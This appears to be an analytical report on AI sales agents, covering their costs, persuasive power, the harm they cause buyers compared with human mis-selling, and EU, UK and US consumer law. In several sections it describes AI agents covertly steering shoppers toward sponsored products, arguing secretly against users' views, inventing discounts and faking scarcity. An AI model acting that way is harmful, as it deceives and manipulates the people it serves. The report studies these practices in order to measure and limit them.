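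Cheap AI therefore adds most influence where customers currently have nobody to talk to. Many customers are in that position because human chat is an expensive way to gain extra buyers. At 1.3 extra buyers per 100 conversations, each extra buyer costs about $262 with human staff and $4.60 with AI. Only shops with expensive products can afford $262, which may be why 17 of the 20 staffed sites in Tannenbaum's trial sold furniture or accommodation.

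On the retail platform, the extra buyers spent only about $21 each. An AI agent that cost $4.60 per extra buyer would make money if the platform kept more than about 22% of that spending. At ten times that cost, the agent would lose money even if the platform kept the full $21.

### When the seller has to find the customers

Visitors to a website are already there, but many sellers have to pay to find someone to talk to. If it costs A dollars to get one person into a conversation, then AI's cost advantage is:

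> (A + 3.40) / (A + 0.06)

This falls from 57 when A is zero to 4.2 when A is $1 and 1.7 when A is $5, so cheap conversation doesn't help much if attention is expensive.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with videos and campaign adverts in experiments with 10,417 people. The chatbots changed opinions about as much as the videos and adverts. The researchers estimated that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning, including the cost of getting people's attention. A campaign could persuade about 1.4 to 2.1 times as many people for the same money if it could find enough people willing to chat. The researchers thought ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand.

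AI models have improved since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts in experiments with 19,145 people. Better models should lower the cost of persuading someone who is already chatting, but they don't make anyone more willing to start a chat.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that experiments make persuasion look easy because participants have agreed to pay attention. When one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections used AI to text voters, only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, a million texts would produce 17,000 replies and 1,700 to 3,400 long exchanges. This is a tiny share of voters, but more than most campaigns could handle with human staff.

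Tadepalli also points out that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated adverts in those elections, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about AI sellers, because an advert isn't a conversation and polls can be wrong for many reasons. The low reply rate is more informative. Shoppers should be more willing to chat than voters, since they often have questions, but an unexpected message from a shop could easily get as few replies.

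People can avoid sales calls more easily now that many phones can make unknown callers state their business before the phone rings. AI also makes calling cheaper for every company at once. If people will take only a fixed number of sales calls, doubling the number of calls halves the share they answer, and no more people are persuaded. It is unclear how many sales calls AI agents already make.

### Assistants with a billion users

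General chatbots already have a large audience. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* cites a 2025 estimate that 2.1% of ChatGPT conversations involved products that people could buy. If that share still holds and each user has just one conversation a week, about 21 million conversations a week involve such products.

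OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026. The number of advertisers grew from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 by October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's advertising revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion in August. The rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes's *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

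The last figure is calculated as if one of the busiest shopping periods of the year were typical, yet it comes to at most $3 a year per weekly user. Revenue also shows only what advertisers are willing to pay, not whether the adverts work. In August, some advertising agencies complained that they weren't seeing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

These adverts aren't sales agents either. A language model infers what the user wants over several messages, and an auction helps decide which advert appears (Osmundson, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026), but a separate system writes ChatGPT's replies (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, 2026). This separation matters a lot for steering because, in the e-book experiment, an agent that argued for sponsored books had far more effect than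 one that only showed them first.

### Many shoppers ask AI, but few let it buy

Perplexity, an AI search company, added a way to buy products in November 2024, and ChatGPT followed in April 2025, according to PYMNTS's *When Chatbots Replace Search Bars, Who Wins at Checkout?*. More than half of Black Friday shoppers in 2026 used AI to help them choose, but AI agents placed about one in 6,150 orders, according to Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*. AI's influence on what people buy is probably much larger than its share of checkouts, but these figures don't measure how many people would have bought something else without it.

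Salesforce, which sells AI agents to retailers, gives much larger numbers. It forecast that during Cyber Week, the main week of holiday sales, AI would influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide, or 21% of the total. TMTPost's (钛媒体) *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026) reports that Salesforce expected AI-influenced sales to grow by 13% and all online sales by 6%, which implies that AI's share was already about 20% a year earlier. Visits to shops from AI services had meanwhile doubled. Much of the $75.8 billion therefore probably comes from older tools, such as automatic product recommendations, rather than from conversations.

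Salesforce also compared retailers with and without shopping agents. The forecast was that sales would grow seven times as fast at retailers with agents. During Cyber Week, they grew 69% faster, or 1.7 times as fast, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026).

The two numbers may cover different periods, and a ratio of growth rates can change a lot when the rates are small. If other retailers grew by 5%, growing 69% faster would mean growth of 8.5%. Retailers that buy AI agents may also be richer or better run than those that don't, so the agents might explain little of even this 3.5-point gap.

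According to Salesforce, about one in five shoppers began their Cyber Week shopping with AI. Its survey of 501 Australians found the same share, and 37% had tried a personal AI agent, as reported in Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week*. People can try an agent once without letting it do their shopping, which would explain why so many have used one while agents place so few orders.

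### Gains at another shop's expense

Suppose two shops each sell 1,000 sofas a month. The first adds an AI agent and sells 80 more, 50 of which the second shop would have sold. The second shop then adds an equally good agent, wins back those 50 sales and makes 30 extra. Both shops now sell 1,030 sofas a month, an increase of 3% rather than the 8% the first shop gained when only it had an agent.

A randomized trial at either shop would still show an effect of about 8%, because it compares visitors who can use that shop's agent with visitors who can't. The trial would correctly measure what the shop would lose by switching its agent off. But adding up these results across many shops would overstate the increase in total purchases.

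Some sales also displace others within the same shop. Tannenbaum notes that when one group of visitors books a hotel room, the other groups no longer can. When the hotel is full, a more persuasive agent changes who gets a room but not how many rooms the hotel fills.

Competition could do less to limit a general chatbot that steers buyers than shops' agents that sell to them. Two shops' agents may argue for different sofas, which gives the buyer a chance to hear the drawbacks of each. But many people ask only one general chatbot, with no rival agent to correct it.

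Buyers' own AI agents could provide some of that correction. An agent could question ten shops without tiring and refuse offers without guilt. It could also ask for prices in a table, which sharply reduced sponsored recommendations in the simulated flight tests. However, the company that provides the agent may also sell advertising, so the agent may not act in the buyer's interest. Agents also place too few orders to limit sellers much yet.

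### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

A chatbot that people use every day could also try to influence them gradually. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

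Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Timing may explain part of the gap, because the open conversation came at the end and its effect had less time to wear off. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the 21 points faded at that rate, about 8 would remain, still much more than 1.

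More likely, the covert chatbot rarely had a chance to argue, because it had to wait for the user to raise the topic. The 1-point average includes people who seldom or never did. If only one user in ten raised it, for example, the average effect on those users could have been about 10 points. In the model's terms, the chatbot engaged few of the users it reached. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with openly persuasive conversations probably overstate the political risk, since a chatbot can't force people to have such conversations.

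This makes it less likely that a chatbot could slowly create demand for products its users never ask about. It is weaker evidence against steering, because shoppers raise the topic themselves and often don't have strong preferences. The covert e-book agent steered people in a single conversation.

Repeating an open pitch would also have a limited effect. Suppose a seller talks to someone once a month, each conversation has the same initial effect, and 40% of the total effect remains by the next one. The total would then level off at 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the effect of one conversation. More frequent pitches could build up a larger effect, unless they annoyed the customer into leaving.

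### Could AI sellers become more skilled too?

AI's advantage could come to depend more on skill, because companies can improve software faster than they can train people. In the call-center experiment, good techniques spread through structured meetings between pairs of coworkers. A company can update every copy of its AI agent at once with the best approach it has found.

Tannenbaum trained Javo from a freely available model that scored 5.73 out of 10 in simulated sales. Training it to imitate the sellers in real conversations raised the score to 6.51. Tannenbaum then trained it on 190,000 pairs of replies from similar points in conversations. In each pair, one reply came before progress towards a sale and the other came before the customer stalled or left. After this and some training on following shops' rules, the score was 7.01.

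The training took 2,240 hours of chip time, which would cost less than $7,000 at $3 an hour, though collecting millions of conversations would cost much more. The method is also weak because a reply that comes before a sale didn't necessarily cause it, and simulated scores predict real sales poorly.

AI agents are also much cheaper to test on real customers. Suppose a shop wants to test whether a new opening question raises the conversion rate among people who chat from 11.26% to 11.82%, a relative gain of 5%. It would need about 50,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. At Tannenbaum's prices, those 100,000 conversations would cost about $6,000 with AI and $340,000 with people. Human staff would also have to stick closely to the version they were assigned. Ten successive gains of 5% would raise conversion by 63% in total (1.05 to the power 10), although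 later improvements would probably be harder to find.

These tests will favor whatever sells, including false claims, unless the company also measures honesty. An error in an update also reaches every customer. In Tannenbaum's trial, an alert about unauthorized discounts led to pauses on two sites.

It is less clear how much personal data would help. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports a study of more than 42,000 people in the UK which found that tailoring arguments to the listener had little effect. Training models to persuade and telling them to use more facts helped more. But that study was about politics, and a shop that knows a customer's shoe size and past returns can make a better recommendation without arguing any better. Data could also show when someone is about to replace a washing machine, so the agent could contact them when they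 are most likely to reply.

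## How much harm do effects of this size imply?

A shop gets an extra sale whether its chatbot wins the customer over with a useful fact or an invented discount. A sales effect therefore doesn't show whether buyers gained or lost. To estimate harm, we need to know what the changed purchases cost the people who made them:

> harm to buyers = people moved × average loss per changed purchase

"People moved" includes people who switch products and people who would otherwise have bought nothing. The loss depends on what each person would have done without the seller. Suppose someone would have paid $600 for a sofa worth $700 to them, a gain of $100. An agent steers them to an $800 sofa worth $750 to them, which leaves them $50 down. Their loss is $150 compared with buying the first sofa. If the agent had found them a $600 sofa worth $850 to them, the loss would have been −$150, meaning the agent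 helped them.

The formula leaves out the seller's gain. If a shopper overpays by $2, the shop gains that $2, so nothing is wasted. But some of the loss is waste when a shopper buys a sofa that nobody wants to use.

### Two dollars or five hundred

If a million people visit shops where an AI agent steers purchases, about 8% of them might chat with it, as in Tannenbaum's trial. Suppose the agent changes what 34.4% of those people buy, which was the gap between the persuading and neutral agents in the e-book experiment. It would then change 1,000,000 × 0.08 × 0.344 = 27,520 purchases.

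| Average loss per changed purchase | Total loss to buyers |
|---|---|
| −$5 (the agent finds better products) | −$137,600 |
| $2 | $55,040 |
| $500 | $13,760,000 |

These inputs are illustrative. The 34.4% comes from people choosing between free e-books, and an agent would surely redirect fewer people if the choice could cost them $500. But even if it redirected a tenth as many, the total loss would be about $1.4 million, 25 times the loss in the $2 case. The two totals would be equal only if the agent in the $500 case redirected about one in 730 of the people it talked to.

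The kind of product therefore matters at least as much as the agent's persuasive power. An agent that redirects 34.4% of people can't triple its effect, while the loss per purchase can easily vary by a factor of several hundred.

The same average loss can also be spread differently across buyers. An average of $2 could mean that every buyer lost $2, or that one in 250 lost $500 and the rest lost nothing.

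Losses in experiments with AI agents have been near the bottom of this range. The steering chatbot in the clothing experiment raised spending by about €1, with no sign of better quality. When the chatbot in the savings experiment promoted the worse fund, it moved about 29% of investors into it. That mistake cost at most about 6 pence on average, so the bad advice cost less than 2 pence per investor. Evidence on how much a bad sale can cost comes from human sellers.

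### What bad advice from people costs

Mis-selling means selling a product that doesn't suit the buyer, through bad advice, pressure or concealment. *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) tested for it by sending trained customers to life insurance agents in India. In the main experiment, the customers made 557 visits, following memorized scripts. In 258 of these visits, the customers said they wanted affordable cover to provide for their family if they died early.

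Term insurance suits such a customer. It is cheap because it pays out only if he dies within a set period. Whole-life and endowment policies combine cover with savings and cost far more. Only 5% of agents recommended term insurance alone, while 74% recommended whole-life insurance alone.

Anagol and colleagues worked out the cost of this advice for a 35-year-old man who wants 500,000 rupees of cover. An endowment policy from India's largest insurer costs him 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years and pays about 878,000 rupees when he turns 60. He could instead buy term insurance for 2,767 rupees a year and put the difference into government savings certificates that pay 8%. After paying the last nine years' premiums from these savings, he would have 1,321,686 rupees at 60. His family would also get more if he died before then.

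The endowment policy leaves him 443,686 rupees worse off after 25 years. Discounted at the same 8% a year, the loss is about 65,000 rupees on the day he signs, or roughly $1,300 at the exchange rate at the time of the study. The example is realistic, because agents who recommended whole-life insurance to such customers typically suggested a similar amount of cover for about 28,000 rupees a year.

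These customers had asked for cheap cover, though some people might want a policy that penalizes them for failing to save. For those people, other Indian accounts also locked savings away and paid much better returns.

A more serious limitation is that the study recorded what agents recommended, not what real customers bought. The $1,300 loss applies only to someone who would otherwise have bought term insurance and saved the difference in premiums. A father who would otherwise have had no insurance may be better off with a poor policy, because his family would get 500,000 rupees if he died the next year.

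Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) ran a similar test in the United States for *The Market for Financial Advice*. Professional mystery shoppers made more than 250 visits to financial advisers around Boston and asked how to invest their retirement savings, according to a summary by Schoar (2015). Some arrived with a risky habit, such as buying investments that had recently gone up. Others already held a sensible mix of index funds, which track the market and charge low fees.

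Advisers encouraged index funds in only 7.5% of sessions and pushed hard for actively managed funds, which charge more, in half of all sessions. They pushed these funds even when the client already had a low-fee, well-diversified portfolio. Advisers with a legal duty to act in the client's interest gave better advice than ordinary brokers.

The mystery shoppers didn't invest any money, so their visits can't show how much the advice would cost a real client. The behavioral science organization ideas42, which worked on the study, says in *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018) that conflicts of interest in the investment industry cost Americans $17 billion a year and lower individual returns by an average of 1%. If that means one percentage point a year, someone with $50,000 loses about $500 in the first year. Over 30 years, $50,000 would grow to about $287,000 at 6% a year, but to about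 $216,000 at 5%.

The British scandal over payment protection insurance (PPI) provides evidence from real sales. Lenders sold PPI alongside loans and credit cards to cover repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost their job. Firms paid customers £38.3 billion in refunds and compensation between January 2011 and December 2019, according to *Monthly PPI refunds and compensation* from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms.

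The FCA reported in 2020 that customers had made more than 32.4 million complaints, and that firms had paid in over 80% of cases where the person had held a policy. Payouts averaged about £1,200 per complaint, and more per successful one. This is only a rough measure of loss, because some people who got refunds had benefited from being insured, and other buyers lost money but never complained.

| Case | Rough loss per buyer |
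|---|---|
| Savings chatbot, worse of two funds | Up to about 6 pence |
| Clothing chatbot | About €1, if quality was the same |
| US investment advice, $50,000 invested | About $500 in the first year |
| Indian endowment policy | About $1,300 when signing |
| British payment protection insurance | About £1,200 per complaint |

The $500 scenario is therefore quite ordinary for financial products. AI agents already sell some of them, such as the loan renewals in the telephone experiment.

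When an AI agent replaces a human seller, the harm it adds is the harm it causes minus the harm the human would have caused. Human agents in the Indian study gave such poor advice that software could easily do better. But an AI agent could reach more people. If it caused half as many bad purchases per conversation and had three times as many conversations, total harm would rise by 50%.

### The cost of saying no

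Sellers can also harm people who don't buy anything, by making it unpleasant to refuse. DellaVigna and colleagues estimated this harm in their door-to-door charity experiment, using visits to 7,668 households in towns around Chicago. The collectors asked for money for either a well-known local children's hospital or an unfamiliar charity from another state.

When a flyer announces a collector's visit, we would expect people who enjoy giving to make sure they are home and people who dread refusing to avoid it. Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The flyer reduced this share by 9%, and a flyer with a box to decline the visit reduced it by 23%. Only one household donated by mail or online, so the people who avoided the collector weren't just giving in a more convenient way.

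To put a dollar value on this avoidance, the researchers also asked 11,900 households to complete a survey and varied the payment from nothing to $10. The change in how many people opened the door for more money showed how strongly they responded to a dollar. That made it possible to estimate how many dollars it was worth to them to avoid a collector. The model assumes that the discomfort is greatest for people who give nothing and disappears at $10:

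> cost of pressure = S × ($10 − donation), for donations below $10

For the hospital, S was about 0.375, so refusing cost a person $3.75, and giving $4 still cost them $2.25 on top of the gift. Refusing the out-of-state charity cost $1.44, though this estimate is much less certain. Under other assumptions about how generous people are, the cost of refusing the hospital ranged from about $2.40 to $5.

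A visit to collect for the hospital left households $1.10 worse off on average, even after counting the pleasure some people got from giving. Out of every 100 households, about 35 opened the door and gave nothing, and together they lost about $130. The net loss for all 100 households was $110, so donors as a group gained slightly, although about half of them would have preferred not to meet the collector. A sales trial would miss most of this harm because it fell on people who gave nothing.

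It is unclear how much of this pressure a machine can exert. DellaVigna and colleagues expect their results to extend to other high-pressure appeals, including those by phone, but to apply less to low-pressure ones such as letters. A chat window is probably closer to a letter. It is harder to say whether a voice agent on the phone is more like a letter or a human caller. The debt collection studies suggest that software is easier to refuse than a person, but they didn't measure how unpleasant people found refusing.

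Small harms could still add up if AI makes many more calls. If refusing an AI caller causes 10 cents' worth of annoyance, about 38 refusals do as much harm as one refusal on the doorstep.

Companies could reduce this cost by letting people decline a call in advance. In the charity model, the box on the flyer cut the average household's loss from $1.10 to 56 cents. The hospital also raised more after paying the collectors, about 29 cents per household with the box compared with 24 cents without a flyer, partly because collectors could skip the homes that had opted out.

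### What returns and complaints miss

Trials of AI agents mostly use return rates to measure regret, and these barely changed in the experiments by Fang and colleagues and by Tannenbaum. But if returning a product takes $10 worth of effort, someone who overpaid by $2 won't bother, even if they find out. Return rates therefore can't rule out small losses to many people.

They also don't help with a flight that someone has already taken, and they come far too early for a policy whose cost becomes clear after 25 years.

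Cancellations are more informative for long contracts. According to industry figures in Deccan Chronicle's *Majority of life insurance customers say agents prioritize commissions over their needs*, 67% to 70% of Indian life insurance policies were still active after 13 months, and 45% to 49% after 61 months. Some of the customers who stopped paying probably regretted buying, but others may have run out of money. Cancellations can also understate regret when leaving is expensive. At the time of the Indian study, customers who stopped paying for some policies within three years got nothing back, which gave them a reason to keep paying for policies they disliked.

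Complaints can take many years to arrive. When the FCA published *Redress for payment protection insurance (PPI) mis-sales* in 2014, firms had handled over 13 million complaints and paid more than £16 billion, and the FCA believed the issue was entering its "final stages." Firms paid about £22 billion more by the end of 2019.

The number of complaints also depends on publicity. The FCA set a deadline of August 2019 for complaints and advertised it for two years. Customers made 3.7 million complaints in the first ten months of the campaign and 8.9 million in the last 14. Firms had also written to some customers who hadn't complained but were at high risk of having a bad policy, which suggests that some affected customers weren't complaining. A low number of complaints in an AI agent's first year would therefore be weak evidence that it treats customers well.

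Telling people how an agent influenced them, then letting them choose again, can reveal harm they hadn't noticed. In the e-book experiment, this led some readers to give up their books, though perhaps partly out of annoyance. A better test would show buyers what a neutral agent would have recommended and offer them a free swap.

Researchers can also look for bad advice before anyone loses money, as they did in India and Boston. They could give a human adviser and an AI agent the same customer and check whether each recommends a suitable product. This works best for products like insurance and index funds, where a calculation can show that one option is worse. It is less useful for novels or sofas, because the right choice depends on taste.

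### Who is most exposed?

People who know little about a product seem to get worse advice. In another 217 visits to Indian insurance agents, the customers all said they wanted cover, not an investment. Some said they had shopped around and knew the main types of policy, while others said they didn't understand insurance very well. Agents included term insurance in 27% of their recommendations to the first group and 18% of those to the second. The difference is only marginally significant, and even customers who seemed knowledgeable usually got bad advice.

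AI could have a similar effect on inexperienced online shoppers. Their spending rose by a larger percentage in the experiments by Fang and colleagues, either because AI informed them or because they were easier to sway.

Customers with a mistaken belief are also at risk, because a seller can make the sale by agreeing with them. Anagol and colleagues found that Indian agents responded about as much to what customers had heard about a policy as to what they needed, even when correcting the customer would have earned the agent more commission. The Boston advisers likewise tended to reinforce mistakes that made it easier to sell expensive funds. An AI agent could do the same, since chatbots often affirm what people already want to do.

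Trust can also leave buyers exposed to bad advice. Agents who sold policies from government-owned Indian insurers were 12 percentage points less likely than agents for private insurers to include term insurance in their recommendations. Anagol and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that poorer households trust the government-owned insurers more.

The same loss also does more harm to someone with less money. In the simulated flight tests, AI models recommended the expensive flight less often to customers who seemed poor, but still about half the time.

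If AI agents exert less social pressure than human salespeople, they may be safer for people who find it hard to refuse a salesperson. Less pressure wouldn't protect people who can't check what an agent tells them. AI could therefore change who is harmed by bad selling even if the total harm stays the same.

### When changing a purchase helps the buyer

An agent that promotes the better product could prevent some of these losses. When the chatbot in the savings experiment promoted the better fund, the share of people who chose it rose from about 64% to 89%.

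AI could also correct bad advice that comes from ignorance. The published version of the Indian study by Anagol and colleagues adds a survey of agents, which linked poor advice to both their commissions and their limited knowledge of the products. In the more recent industry report, 60% of agents didn't understand the internal rate of return, a standard way to measure what an investment earns. An AI agent could compare the endowment policy with term insurance and savings in seconds. But its knowledge wouldn't help customers if the insurer told it to promote the endowment policy.

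Second opinions might help even then. Some of the Indian customers who needed term insurance told the agent they had heard that whole-life insurance was a good product. When they said they had heard this from a friend, 9% of agents included term insurance in their recommendation, compared with 19% when they said they had heard it from a competing agent. An AI assistant that works for the buyer could make it much easier to consult a competitor, or at least to mention one.

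An agent can also help most of its customers and still do harm overall. Suppose that 90% of the 27,520 people in the earlier example gain $5 each from a better match, while the other 10% lose $50 each. The gains come to $123,840 and the losses to $137,600. A survey would show that nine out of ten customers were better off, but all the customers together would have lost $13,760.

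## Do distrust, disclosure and consumer law limit an AI seller's influence?

Distrust protects buyers only if it changes what they do, and in some experiments it didn't. In Zac and Gal's clothing experiment, people who used chatbots trusted them less than others trusted ordinary search, but spent more. In the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, people found AI's advice more convincing than a person's, yet it had no clear effect on how much they pledged. Surveys of how much people trust AI are therefore a poor guide to how much it influences them.

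### Which machine advice do people resist?

People sometimes avoid machine advice and sometimes prefer it, according to experiments reviewed in *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2020). In some experiments, people avoided an algorithm's forecasts even when it had outperformed humans. In others, they preferred an algorithm's judgment to a person's, both for numerical forecasts and for matters of taste such as music and dating recommendations.

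Control seems to matter more, since people were more willing to use an algorithm's forecasts if they could adjust them. A shopping agent that lets customers edit its shortlist might therefore meet less resistance, even if the list is no better.

Buyers need to doubt the seller's motives, as well as the AI's competence, to protect themselves from a competent AI instructed to act against their interests. They may doubt those motives less when dealing with software than with a person. Readers of the labeled charity appeals suspected AI fundraisers of less manipulative intent than human ones. Schanke and colleagues also review studies of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. In some, people refused stingy offers more often from a person than from a computer, though another found the opposite. Shoppers might likewise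 accept a poor price from software that would offend them if a salesperson offered it.

### Making a chatbot seem more human

Schanke and colleagues tested whether a more humanlike manner helps a chatbot close deals. In late 2018, they built a chatbot for an American retailer that buys used women's clothing. Customers told it what they wanted to sell, and it offered a price. If they accepted, it took their address and produced a shipping label, which counted as a completed transaction.

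The chatbot had up to three human-like features, which a computer assigned at random:

- a first name, casual language and typing indicators
- a delay that imitated someone typing 70 words a minute
- a joke just before the offer

With none of these features, 2.6% of customers completed the transaction. With all three, the rate was 10.8 percentage points higher, or about 13%.

However, only 323 people took part in the experiment, and 27 of them completed a transaction. If chance spread the features evenly, about 40 people got none and about 40 got all three, so the comparison is between roughly one transaction and five. A second experiment, with 546 people, is more reliable but tested only the name, language and typing indicators. These raised the completion rate by about 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from just above zero to about 10 points.

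The more human chatbot also made customers more sensitive to the price the retailer offered. The retailer normally offered $3.50 per item, and the first experiment randomly varied this amount. With all three features, each extra dollar per item raised the completion rate by about 15 percentage points, while customers who used the plain chatbot showed no clear response. According to the fitted model, cutting the offer to $3 would lower the human-like chatbot's rate from about 13% to 5%, roughly the same as the plain chatbot's. These estimates are noisy too, but the published version, *Estimating the Impact of “Humanizing” Customer Service Chatbots*, reports the same pattern.

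Schanke and colleagues suggest that customers who feel they are dealing with a person start to question whether the offer is fair, or to negotiate. If so, a human manner helps a company with good offers more than one with bad offers. That would protect buyers a little, but only where they can judge the offer. The customers in this study only had to judge a single price for clothes they owned, whereas caring more about fairness wouldn't help someone who can't tell a good savings plan from a bad one.

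The plain chatbot opened by calling itself an automated service bot, while the human-like version gave a name such as Teddy and didn't mention being a bot. Some of the 5-point gain may therefore have come from not disclosing that it was a bot, rather than from its friendliness.

### Does announcing an AI still cost sales?

The 2019 loan experiment, in which early disclosure cut purchases by about 80%, is still the clearest test of how much disclosure reduces sales. We have no newer sales trial that randomly varied whether a modern agent disclosed that it was an AI. Javo told every visitor that it was an AI and still sold about as well as chat staff. But Tannenbaum didn't test a version without the disclosure, so we can't tell whether it would have sold more.

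The difference may come from who started the conversation. The lender phoned its customers, who could hang up as soon as they heard that the caller was a bot, while Javo's customers had chosen to open a chat. Experience with AI may matter as well. Many people in 2019 had used only bots that couldn't follow a conversation, so they had reason to expect a waste of time. If those experiences explain most of the lost sales, disclosure should reduce sales less as people get used to better bots. But AI callers could go on losing sales, however well they talk, if the main reason is that customers didn't ask for the call.

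*Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025), a German trial, may provide evidence. In the registered design, an AI agent phones 8,000 customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. Half of them hear an extra sentence explaining why an AI is calling, for example because it can offer an earlier appointment. The calls were due to end in December 2025, but the registry still listed no results in June 2026.

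Even with results, the trial may be hard to interpret. According to the registration, all customers due for a call on the same day hear the same version, so the trial compares about 19 working days rather than 8,000 independent customers. A few unusual days could distort the result. If the standard greeting doesn't reveal that the caller is an AI, the extra sentence does, and the trial would measure the combined effect of disclosure and justification. The trial also counts appointments, which cost the customer nothing.

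Disclosure has a more basic weakness as a protection against steering, because a buyer who learns that the seller is a machine still doesn't know which product it is promoting. The warning and sponsorship labels in the e-book experiment did provide that information, but even they probably removed no more than a third of the agent's influence.

### Would rules for human sellers work on software?

In the EU and Britain, people who buy online or by phone usually have 14 days to cancel for any reason, whether a person or an AI agent sold them the product. This helps buyers who regret giving in to pressure, but it does much less for those who haven't noticed anything wrong. Some readers in the e-book experiment gave up their books only after learning what the agent had promoted, and they wouldn't have learned this just by having two weeks to cancel. The right to cancel also excludes hotel bookings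 for fixed dates, which were among the things Javo sold.

Suitability duties require sellers to recommend only products that fit the customer. The Boston study offers some evidence for duties of this kind, since advisers who had to act in the client's interest gave better advice than ordinary brokers. However, advisers choose their jobs, and more scrupulous people may have chosen the stricter one. A duty that works by attracting honest people won't improve an AI agent, which will only be as honest as the company makes it. But penalties usually fall on the company as well as the adviser, so the duty can still work if the company fears being penalized.

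Rules that require sellers to disclose commissions can lead them to promote products the rules don't cover. Anagol and colleagues found that when India made insurance agents disclose their commission on one type of policy, agents recommended it less often but switched to other policies with high commissions they didn't have to disclose.

An AI agent doesn't earn commission, so a rule about salespeople's pay wouldn't apply to it. The money goes to the company, which can instruct or train the agent to favor products that earn the company more. A rule for AI sellers would have to cover payments to the company, and India's experience suggests that it should cover every product the agent can recommend.

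Consent rules can protect people from social pressure because they apply before the conversation starts. In the door-to-door charity experiment, letting households tick a box to decline the visit roughly halved the average household's loss. American rules are stricter for AI callers than for people. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under telephone law, so companies generally need consent before using them for sales calls. A human telemarketer can usually phone anyone who isn't on the national do-not-call list.

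### Current law in the EU, Britain and the United States

The EU's AI Act has required chatbots and similar systems to disclose that they are AI since August 2, 2026, unless this is obvious from the context (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). A recent amendment postponed other parts of the Act, but most of the transparency duties took effect on time (Morgan Lewis, *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules*, 2026). Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million (Feleppa, *AI Act, scattano gli obblighi di trasparenza*, 2026). A European company that used the loan bot today without disclosing that it was AI would almost certainly be breaking the law.

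The AI Act's ban on manipulation, which has applied since February 2025, is much narrower. It covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Talking someone into an insurance policy that leaves them $1,300 worse off might meet that threshold, but steering them to a different $7 e-book is very unlikely to. A regulator would also have to show that the agent had appreciably impaired the buyer's ability to make an informed decision. It is unclear whether a $2 loss for each of a million people would count as significant harm.

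Britain mostly relies on its existing consumer law. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance saying that this law applies to AI agents' conduct as it does to people's, according to HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026). The CMA is worried about agents that pursue sales in ways that leave consumers worse off, and it can fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover (Reed Smith, *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*).

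Under the guidance, companies should test their agents' outputs, monitor them and fix problems quickly. The guidance has no statutory force, but Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers CMA guidance* takes it to mean that companies can't use the complexity of their software as an excuse. On that reading, a shop whose agent invents a discount would be as responsible as if an employee had done it, but somebody would have to notice the error before the shop could be held to account.

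California's bot law, in force since July 2019, bans using an online bot to sell people something by misleading them about whether it is human. It is weaker than the EU rule because it requires an intent to deceive and covers websites and apps but not phone calls. A company that clearly discloses the bot complies with the law, no matter how aggressively the bot then sells.

### The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

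The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, would replace the EU's main law on unfair selling. It would ban traders from running online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in some cases, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

The proposal also lists practices that are always illegal, including repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision and, as Dolejš notes in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, creating an impression of scarcity. AI agents have already done similar things to simulated customers. Whether a chatbot's messages count as part of an "interface" may need clarifying, but false claims about stock would be misleading either way.

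Article 26 covers agents that can conclude contracts for consumers. On first use, people would choose whether to approve every purchase, only some purchases (such as those above a certain price), or none. If the agent's provider gets paid for proposing a purchase or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, even if the user had chosen not to approve purchases. Dolejš reports that Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work the Commission drew on, thinks this disclosure is meant to keep AI agents from becoming "double agents."

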